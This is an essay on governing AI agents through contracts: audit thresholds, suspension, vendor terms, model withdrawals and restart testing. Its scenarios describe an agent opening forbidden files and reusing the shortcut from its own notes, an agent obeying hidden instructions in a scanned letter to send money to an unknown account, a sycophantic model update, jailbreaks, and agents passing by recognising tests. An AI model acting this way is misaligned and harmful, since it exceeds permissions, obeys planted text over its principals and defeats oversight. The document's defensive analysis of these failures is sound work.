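**Late reports.** The 24-hour deadline comes from *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, a set of model clauses for corporate buyers by Bridge, Costales and colleagues. Their fallback is 72 hours from when the vendor confirms the incident, so a slow investigation can delay the notice. Their definition of an AI security incident centres on attacks and data leaks, so the agency should add its own list of severe events. The action is mild because a late report is weak evidence about how the agent is behaving.

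### A slow fault after an update

The vendor announces a model update, the auditor replays old cases and finds no problem, and the agency accepts the update. The auditor begins a new round of the sequential test so that the old version's good results can't offset the new version's bad ones. The agent then starts opening the files of claimants' relatives, though its permissions forbid this. It records the shortcut in notes that it consults on later cases, and the rate of bad cases rises from 1% on the first day to 7% on the seventh.

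| Working day and time | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 07:00 | Vendor installs the update | New round of the test begins |
| Day 6, 10:30 | Auditor finds the fourth bad case, at the 91st check | None; the limit for four was the 36th |
| Day 7, 09:40 | Fifth bad case, at the 103rd check | None; the limit for five was the 82nd |
| Day 7, 10:25 | Sixth bad case, at the 112th check | Inside the limit of 128 |
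| Day 7, 12:10 | Second auditor confirms the count and notifies the head of benefits | Two-hour deadline starts |
| Day 7, 13:50 | Head of benefits orders the stop; the agency disables the agent's passwords | Agent suspended |
| Day 7, 16:30 | Vendor objects to two of the six cases | Agent stays suspended; an expert has three working days |
| Day 10, 15:00 | Expert removes one case | Count falls to five in 112, below the threshold |

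The agency stopped the agent within three and a half hours of finding the sixth bad case, but more than six working days after the update. By then the agent had mishandled about 500 cases, about 370 more than it would have at the old rate.

The agency could shorten the delay with software that compares every log with the permission list. It would have found forbidden files being opened in about 20 cases on the first day and 60 on the third. The schedule could make a rise like that a trigger for tripling the daily audit, without suspending anything.

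After the expert's ruling, a schedule that counted only the original 112 cases would require the agency to restore an agent that was by then mishandling 7% of its work. The auditor should therefore keep checking cases that the agent finished before the stop. If a sample of 20 from the seventh day contains two more bad cases, the corrected count is seven in 132. That is well inside the limit of 174 cases, so the suspension stands.

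### A payment with a disputed cause

On a Friday afternoon the agent orders a payment of £38,000 in backdated benefit to an account that is not on the claimant's file.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, 16:40 | Software holds the payment and alerts the duty officer |
| Friday, 17:40 | The officer is on a train and hasn't answered; software disables the agent's passwords |
| Friday, 18:15 | The officer confirms that the order was real, and tells the vendor to preserve the logs and the model version |
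| Friday, 18:50 | Vendor blames a caseworker who had marked the new account as verified, and wants the agent back on Monday |
| Friday, 20:30 | Vendor admits that only the developer can preserve the model version |
| Saturday, 11:00 | Auditor finds hidden text in a scanned letter telling the agent to trust the new account |
| Monday, 09:00 | Each side still blames the other; caseworkers handle urgent claims |
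| Wednesday, 14:00 | The agent, with a new filter for hidden text, passes all 300 replays and returns to work |

The stop worked, even without the duty officer, because nobody had to settle whose fault the payment was. But the agent kept its access for an hour, long enough to handle about 250 more cases. The software would have held any other large payment to an unknown account, but an attacker who knew the limit could have asked for eight payments of £4,750. A limit on the daily total per account would close that gap.

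The restart would have stalled, perhaps for weeks, if the schedule had required the vendor to "explain the cause", because the vendor would have blamed the caseworker and the agency would have rejected that explanation. The agency needs to know before Wednesday whether the agent would do the same thing again, and the replays show this.

The fee is harder to settle. The vendor wants payment for the lost days because the caseworker made a mistake, and the agency refuses because the agent obeyed a stranger's letter. Both may be partly right. The agency could pay the disputed sum into an account that neither side can draw on alone, and leave the question of fault to an arbitrator.

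### Whether the schedule would hold up

English courts treat a counted threshold differently from a customer's judgement. In *Mid Essex v Compass*, an NHS trust could end a catering and cleaning contract if the contractor received 1,400 failure points in six months, according to Mondaq's *Good faith and long term contracts*. The trust gave the contractor 63,220 points over butter sachets with no use-by date, according to Travers Smith's *Service levels*. The High Court ruled against the trust, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2013.

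The contract had precise rules for calculating points, so each calculation had only one right answer. The trust was simply deciding whether to use an absolute right, and the court saw no need to imply a duty not to act arbitrarily, according to A&O Shearman's *Limitation of contractual discretion and good faith* (2013). Awarding too many points still breached the contract's express terms. Ricciardello writes in *Articles of good faith* that the trust survived its errors partly because both sides accepted that the contractor had passed the threshold anyway.

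In 2015, a court ruled against Portsmouth City Council, which had given its road contractor the maximum penalty points for every failure, however small, in the hope of renegotiating a 25-year contract. The contract set only maximum values, so the council had to decide how many points each failure deserved, and the court required it to do so "honestly and on proper grounds". A trigger for "serious misconduct, in the agency's opinion" would be open to the same review. A count, such as six unauthorised actions in 112 cases, leaves much less to dispute, provided the auditor counts correctly.

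**Cure periods.** Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement both give a party 30 days to fix a material breach. An agent with a 4% rate would produce about 1,300 extra bad cases in that time. The schedule should state that suspension needs no cure period. It should also list what allows termination, such as two suspensions for the same fault in six months. Without that list, the parties may argue about whether a breach was material, which in *Mid Essex* meant substantial and serious.

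**Payment during suspension.** A standard US federal clause, reproduced in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Section F.3*, lets the government stop all or part of a contractor's work at any time for 90 days. Within that period, the government must cancel the order or terminate the work, unless both sides agree to an extension. If work resumes, the contractor gets an equitable adjustment, according to eCFR. The time limit is worth copying because it prevents a suspension from continuing without a decision. The adjustment is better suited to a stop the government orders for its own reasons than to one caused by the contractor's faulty agent.

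**Wrongful stops.** If the expert finds that the count fell short, the agency, like the insurer, should owe only the fee for the lost days. Wrongful termination is riskier because the vendor may claim the profit on the rest of the contract. Under *12.403 Termination*, US federal buyers can end a commercial contract for convenience or for cause. They have some protection because the standard clause treats a mistaken termination for cause as one for convenience. An English agency would have to negotiate a similar term.

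**Penalties.** English courts won't enforce a payment for breach that is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest in performance, a test the UK Supreme Court set in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015). The agency can safely stop paying for days when the agent doesn't work, since it gets no service. A fixed charge of £100,000 for an incident report that arrives an hour late would be at serious risk of failing the test. A charge of £500 for each mishandled case would be easier to defend if the agency had estimated the cost of a mishandled case before signing.

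**Subcontractors.** The integrator needs matching promises from the developer, but integrators often pass the developer's terms down to the customer instead. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that bind the customer to the most current version of Anthropic's terms. Buying through a reseller adds another risk, because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as adapted for US government buyers, let Anthropic cut off an agency immediately if the reseller fails to pay its own bill.

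**Standard terms.** A customer that deals directly with a developer has to make sure that the developer's online terms don't override the schedule. Anthropic's terms supersede all other agreements about the service, and Anthropic can change them on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override the customer's agreement if the two conflict, and they make the customer responsible for what OpenAI's agentic features do on its behalf. Anthropic's terms also put British customers under Irish law and require 45 days of informal talks before arbitration in Dublin. That procedure would be hard to combine with a schedule that gives an English expert three working days to rule.

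The agency could put a short clause under its table to deal with most of these points:

> A suspension under this schedule takes effect at once, with no cure period. The agency owes no fee for suspended days if the confirmed count reached the threshold. If the expert finds that the count did not reach the threshold, the agency owes only the fee for those days. Within 30 days the agency must restart the agent, terminate the contract or agree an extension with the vendor. This schedule prevails over any online terms, including later versions.

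The last sentence binds only the companies that sign it. If the developer doesn't sign, its terms may prevent the integrator from keeping its promise, and the integrator will probably charge for taking that risk.

### What a small customer can get

*Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (Shelkey, 2026), a practitioner's account of recent deals, reports more contracts with accuracy thresholds and duties to fix poor results. Vendors still resist these terms, but large buyers are slowly getting more of them, at least where AI performs critical tasks.

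Bridge and colleagues, who include lawyers from Caterpillar and Capital One, suggest asking for more. Their opening position lets a customer stay on one model version for at least 12 months and refuse an update that makes the service materially worse. If the vendor misses a target other than availability in two consecutive periods, the customer may leave with a refund of prepaid fees. When vendors object that accuracy is probabilistic, Bridge and colleagues advise accepting statistical targets for a few named tasks. But they leave the annex on tasks and measurement blank, and their template settles disputes using the vendor's own data, which the agency should replace with the auditor's count.

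Anthropic's July 2025 terms for the US government contain no threshold for a model's behaviour. They do include a warranty that overall security will not materially decrease, a usage policy that normally stays fixed for the length of an order, and a promise to keep performing during a dispute. A small customer should expect fewer concessions than the government got.

A housing charity that spends £1,000 a month on a model has little chance of negotiating individual terms with a frontier developer, but it can still do a lot on its own.

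| Protection | On the developers' standard terms | What the charity can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Anthropic's customers may leave at any time on notice; OpenAI's may still owe a minimum commitment | Control the agent's passwords and avoid minimum commitments |
| Behaviour thresholds | None | Audit a sample and make its own staff follow the limits |
| Model changes | OpenAI gives notice if an update materially reduces functionality | Choose a dated version and run test prompts each morning |
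| Incident reports | No general promise to report misbehaviour at other customers | Follow developers' and evaluators' published reports |
| Logs | No promise to supply the records an auditor needs | Keep its own |
| Compensation | Generally capped at the past 12 months' fees | Keep enough trained staff to do urgent work |

The charity could usually recover at most £12,000 from either company. Anthropic also excludes the cost of substitute services, so the charity would probably have to pay for temporary caseworkers itself.

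An OpenAI customer has five business days after notice of a material reduction to choose to leave, and must then give 30 days' notice. *OpenAI Business Terms* from ConductAtlas, a site that monitors such contracts, describes the same window. Unless the customer terminates for cause, the unpaid part of a minimum commitment is due immediately when the agreement ends. Prepaying is also risky because OpenAI reserves a right in its *Service Credit Terms* to suspend or terminate the balance, so the charity should buy credit in small amounts.

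Developers keep broader rights to stop service than they give their customers. Anthropic may suspend a customer if serving it would materially increase Anthropic's costs, and accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI's grounds are narrower: legal requirements, a customer's violation, unpaid fees or a security emergency. A customer with any bargaining power should ask for a matching right to pause service without owing a minimum fee. That costs the developer little, and it may be easier to negotiate than an accuracy target.

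If the developer refuses everything, the charity can adopt the schedule as an internal rule. Its trustees would appoint somebody outside the claims team to count, require the manager to stop the agent at the threshold, and demand written reasons for any delay. Five of the six triggers would still work if the charity keeps its own logs, and only the late-report trigger needs a promise from the vendor. The charity would have no claim to a refund, but it could stop the agent as quickly as a customer with a signed schedule.

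## Taking a model out of service and putting it back

Once the head of benefits orders a stop, the agency has to cut off every copy of the agent, keep paying claimants without it and decide when it may return. Two withdrawals of Anthropic's models in 2026 took very different amounts of time. In June, a government order led the company to disable its two newest models for every customer within hours. Replacing Claude at the Pentagon took more than six months. No contractual safety trigger caused either withdrawal, but in both cases customers suddenly had to work out how much they depended on a model.

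### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, was for members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos models through the programme.

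| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warns US officials that users could jailbreak them |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the government's order and disables both models for everyone |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department clears Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" |
| 30 June | The department lifts its restrictions |
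| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud companies to follow |

Amazon's researchers found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out Americans too. O'Brien and colleagues had recommended preparing restrictions on particular groups of users, which would have let Anthropic keep serving Americans.

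The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that officials described their source as a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable the model. They had some reason to worry, because anyone who got completely past Fable's safeguards would have Mythos's hacking abilities.

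Anthropic replied that nobody had done that. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* calls the flaw narrow and warns that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It later reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, could write the exploit code.

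Critics thought Anthropic had handled the warning badly. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) argues that the company's release plan depended on its safeguards, so it should have agreed to re-examine them when officials asked. An official had also told Axios that Anthropic refused a request to delay the release. Uren is equally critical of a system in which national security decisions depend on phone calls from Amazon's chief executive.

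Anthropic has the better argument about the size of the danger, although it ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. If weaker models could do the same work, removing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers. CNAS also reports that in April the UK's AI Security Institute took less than six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one that works on many kinds of forbidden request. GPT-5.5 was still publicly available in June. OpenAI may have fixed that flaw by then, but it is hard to see a consistent threshold in the two cases.

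The order also affected companies with no foreign staff. Any product that sent requests to Fable 5 could stop working, and security teams lost one of their best tools for finding flaws before attackers did. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners after a request from the administration.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker needs. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging.

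Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, to be more certain of catching the dangerous ones. It made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak may therefore produce only an answer that Anthropic would have been willing to give. Anthropic considers Amazon's technique a jailbreak of this kind.

If a contract's withdrawal trigger counts every bypass of a safeguard, a vendor with a wide safety margin will look worse than one that blocks only requests for working malware, because its users have more rules to get around. The auditor should instead measure what each bypass lets the user do.

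### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Much of the June dispute was about how serious the jailbreak was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure it. In July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. CNAS had proposed its own four criteria a few days earlier.

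| Anthropic's criterion | What raises the score | Closest criterion from CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak gives experts abilities that no other available tool offers | Unlocks |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | Universality |
| Ease of weaponisation | A user with little skill can turn it into an attack | None |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Diffusion |

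CNAS's remaining criterion, depth, is whether the jailbreak works only for a single question or also throughout a long task that an agent carries out. This matters to customers who use agents.

The scorer adds up Anthropic's four scores to get a provisional level. People may then raise the level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but may not lower it. This is also a good rule for a withdrawal trigger, because it stops anyone from explaining away a bad score.

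Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that adds none is rated CJS-0 however easily it spreads. The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would probably get that rating. According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the one piece of exploit code. The scale deserves outside scrutiny because this result would favor Anthropic, its main author, in the incident that prompted the scale. CNAS proposes a standing government process to reproduce each jailbreak and test it on other companies' models, so that at least the developer would not be the one making the comparison.

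The score also depends on the date. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw. A contract that uses the scale should fix the date of the comparison, or a vendor could lower the score by waiting for competitors to catch up.

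The scale is still not an agreed standard. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 10 November 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS, the usual scoring system for software flaws. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's criteria. Customers could already use such a score to decide how quickly to act, for example by disconnecting a model from their source code when an independent tester rates a jailbreak "high". But the scale measures what attackers can get from a model, so it would not help with an agent that opens forbidden files on its own.

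### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about which uses of Claude their contract should permit. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being allowed to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". When the talks failed at the end of February 2026, the government gave itself six months to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

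By then Claude was part of other vendors' systems, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, which is used for military intelligence and operations. The six months ran out around the end of August. On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven work had moved months earlier. The last tenth was probably many smaller uses, which are harder to find and have fewer engineers working on them.

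Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the replacements as models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Michael also claimed that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT.

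Both men had reasons to call the change a success. Palantir sells the ability to switch models, and Michael was defending his department's decision. Neither Vincent nor Stan reports any measurement of errors or delays before and after the change. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, more than the models. The claim of no impact may be true, but anyone planning a withdrawal should want measurements of errors and delays to support it.

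Michael did admit one mistake, the Pentagon's reliance on a single model. That dependence also hurt the government in other ways. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 in June.

The courts disagreed about whether the designation was lawful. The Pentagon had used two different laws, which led to two cases. A federal judge in California sided with Anthropic in one. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic said it was considering options including a review by the full court. By then the Pentagon had moved nearly all of its work away from Anthropic, so a later win in court would not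 by itself bring the Pentagon back as a customer.

The majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. Customers may see a vendor's contractual right to withdraw a model as a danger in itself, particularly if the conditions are vague. A short list of triggering events, a warning period wherever safety allows and a tested replacement would address much of that concern.

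### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

A developer can reverse a bad update much faster if it still has the previous version. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, which reduced the problem, and began restoring the earlier version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

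The model had done well in OpenAI's ordinary tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had thought it seemed slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released it. OpenAI later concluded that the testers had noticed something important, and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

No contract obliged OpenAI to act, and no customer could have forced it to. It acted because the fault was obvious to anyone who used the product. If the benefits agency's agent similarly began agreeing with whatever claimants wrote, the fault would be far less visible. The agency might notice only after caseworkers had reviewed hundreds of decisions.

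### Finding every use of the model

An organisation cannot withdraw a model from places it does not know about. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, June advice to customers from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends checking direct and indirect connections, including sales platforms and coding tools that may call the model in the background. It also recommends checking aliases, which are general names, such as "latest", that the vendor can point at a new version. A company that used one could have come to depend on Fable 5 within three days of its release without anyone deciding to.

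The agency's inventory should list, for each use of the model:

- the exact version, and the company and account that run it
- the passwords and permissions it has
- the member of staff responsible for it
- the work that stops if it disappears, and how soon that matters
- what replaces it

Staff will forget some uses, so someone should compare the list with invoices and network records every few months.

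Being able to stop a model quickly does not replace this list. OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research systems can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. That would not have stopped the copy that OpenAI overlooked after the break-in at Hugging Face, because someone has to know a copy exists to send it an instruction.

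### Choosing a fallback

The right fallback depends on why the model was withdrawn. Customers who lost Fable 5 in June could move to Opus 4.8 because the order did not cover it. Switching to another Anthropic model would not have helped the Pentagon, which was leaving Anthropic altogether.

| Reason for withdrawal | Earlier version | Another model from the same developer | Another developer's model | Trained staff |
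|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty update | Yes, if the developer still offers it | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Order against named models | Only if the order leaves it out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Break with the developer | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fault in the customer's own instructions or data | No | Probably not | Probably not | Usually |

Only trained staff can help in all four situations, but they are expensive. If a caseworker can decide 25 cases a day, the agency would need 80 caseworkers to replace an agent that handles 2,000 a day. If it keeps 20, they can decide 500 cases a day, which might be enough for claimants who would otherwise miss rent or a meal. A stop of five working days would leave 7,500 cases waiting. After the agent returned to its normal load, the 20 caseworkers would need 15 working days to clear them.

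A second model can take over some of the work, but only if the agency has tested it on its own cases, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another. The auditors already check 20 random cases a day, so the agency could run the second model on the same cases without letting it act. After a month, the agency would have 400 comparisons and would know whether the second model is better or worse than the agent it may have to suspend. The agency would also need permission to send claimants' data to a second company, which is easier to arrange before an emergency.

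The planned suspensions recommended for the insurer should cover different kinds of loss. Staff might work one quarter as if the current version were unavailable, and the next as if all of the developer's models were. In the second exercise, they would quickly find out whether the supposedly independent fallback depends on a model from the same developer.

### Stopping without losing track of the work

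The benefits agent handles about 250 cases an hour, so it will be in the middle of several when somebody stops it. If the agency simply cuts the connection, one claimant may have a payment order with no decision letter, and another a letter with no payment. For a fault that is not causing immediate harm, the agency could stop the agent in stages:

1. Hold outgoing payments and letters.
2. Send new cases to the fallback.
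3. Give the agent a few minutes to finish open cases, without releasing any payments.
4. Revoke its passwords, including those of scheduled jobs and of other agents it has started.
5. Copy the logs, the settings and any notes the agent keeps for itself.
6. Give caseworkers a list of every unfinished case.

A severe event calls for holding payments and revoking passwords at once, and sorting out the unfinished cases afterwards.

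If the agency restored the old model after the slow fault but kept the agent's notes describing the forbidden shortcut, the old model might copy that shortcut. The agency should also restore a copy of the notes from before the fault, and keep the later ones as evidence.

Decisions the agent made while it was faulty should also be reopened, starting with refusals. Most owners in Johnson and colleagues' study failed to do this.

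**Notice.** In June, Anthropic's customers got essentially no warning. A vendor can promise to forward any order affecting the customer's model within an hour of receiving it, unless the law forbids this, and to name the models that remain available. The agency should tell claimants if their payments will be late. Greenberg Traurig advises keeping a record of when access stopped and which model replaced the old one. The agency will need this record if a claimant challenges a decision from that week.

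A customer usually can't take a developer's model when it leaves, but it can take the data and other materials that made the model useful. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* suggests contractual rights to export prompts, instructions, test sets, logs and the data used to adapt the model. It also suggests a fixed transition period, agreed rates for the vendor's help, and a duty to cooperate with the replacement vendor. These terms are best agreed at the start, because a vendor has little reason to offer good terms once it has lost the customer.

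Morgan Lewis advises customers to ask what they would need to switch within 90 to 180 days. The Pentagon, with far more money and influence than most customers, needed more than six months. An organisation whose agent is deeply embedded in other software should probably plan for the longer period and arrange a fallback to do the work in the meantime.

### Who decides that a model may return

The June order did not state what would end it. Officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, but Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what the company had to do. Anthropic designed the repair, CAISI (the US government's centre for testing AI) tested the old and new safeguards, and the Commerce Department made the decision. That division of work was sensible, but there was no written test, so Anthropic could not know when it had done enough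 and outsiders could not tell whether the department had given in to pressure.

The models also returned to service in a sensible order. Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards, because the government could approve each organisation that used it. Fable 5, which is open to the public, could return only once the new classifier was ready and the controls were lifted.

In the agency's contract, the vendor should repair the agent, the auditor should test it, and the head of benefits should decide whether to restart it. The head of benefits will be under pressure from the backlog, so the contract should not allow a restart without the auditor's signed result. The vendor should not certify its own repair, even though it may know most about the fault, because it loses money every day while the agent is out of service.

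A good restart test checks, among other things, whether the original fault comes back. A vendor can train a filter to block the exact cases it has seen, so the auditor should give the vendor only a few examples of the fault and keep the others for the test. Outsiders can also help. After Fable 5 returned, the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four frontier models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards held, while those of two competitors' models were each broken for under $300. Anthropic also opened a programme through which anyone can report ways to get past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme's openness but points out that it doesn't pay and leaves out biological and chemical weapons, and that most developers exclude jailbreaks from such programmes.

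The auditor should also check what the repair has made worse. Fable 5's new classifier blocked harmless requests more often. An agent that refused every case would pass any test that counted only unauthorised actions. Suppose the agency's agent used to refer 5% of ordinary cases to a caseworker and refers 15% after the repair. The extra 200 cases a day would take eight more caseworkers to handle. The contract could set a limit on referrals, say 8%, above which the vendor has to improve the repair or pay for the extra staff.

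Even then, a faulty agent may pass by luck or because it recognises the test. The agency can limit the damage by giving it a tenth of its normal work at first. Detection speed depends on how many cases the auditors check, not on how many the agent handles. If they still check 20 random cases a day, they will detect a 4% rate of bad cases in about nine working days on average, the same as before. The agent would mishandle about 72 cases in that time, compared with 720 at full volume. Starting at a tenth delays the agent's full return and lengthens the backlog, so the agency might move to half the normal work after a clean week.

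### Models that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that somebody controls access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Each copy runs on the user's own machines without contacting the developer, who cannot turn it off and usually does not know who has it. Users also adapt these models and share the modified versions. The developer can delete the original page, change the licence or publish a warning, but existing copies keep working.

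Open weights also limit what a recall of another model can achieve. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Amazon's report, comes from a Chinese family of open-weight models, so no US order to Anthropic could make that ability unavailable. Uren expects models as capable as Mythos 5 to be running on people's desks within a year or two, at which point arguments about export controls "will seem quaint". He may be right about models already published, but withdrawing a stronger model that its developer still hosts can give defenders some time.

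The same property is an advantage for a customer worried about losing its model. An agency that holds the weights of a fallback model can keep using it after a dispute with the developer, or after the developer goes bankrupt or retires the model, as long as the agency has the machines and staff to run it. This may be one reason the Pentagon included Nemotron among its replacements.

A contract can provide for taking an open-weight model out of service at one customer, though it can't recall the model everywhere. If an integrator runs the model for the agency, the integrator can promise to stop it on the same triggers and within the same two hours as any other model. If the agency runs the model itself, it can use the trigger schedule as an internal rule. Either way, the agency controls the agent's passwords, which matter more to claimants than whether copies of the model exist elsewhere.

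The contract should also cover three matters that a hosted service would normally handle. Someone has to watch for warnings about the model, because the developer may not know that the agency uses it. The integrator should have to delete a withdrawn version from its machines and backups, apart from one sealed copy for investigators, and confirm this in writing. The auditor should be able to search for leftover copies by their cryptographic fingerprints. This search finds only exact copies, so the integrator should keep a list of every adapted version.

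A developer has more control over a model before it publishes the weights. It could offer the model only through its own service for the first six months, while users look for dangerous behaviour, and give early copies only to companies that have agreed to delete them on request. Those companies could break their promise, and one leaked copy would end the developer's control. A developer should test for any failure that would make it want to recall the model before publishing the weights, because afterwards it can only ask people to stop using the model.
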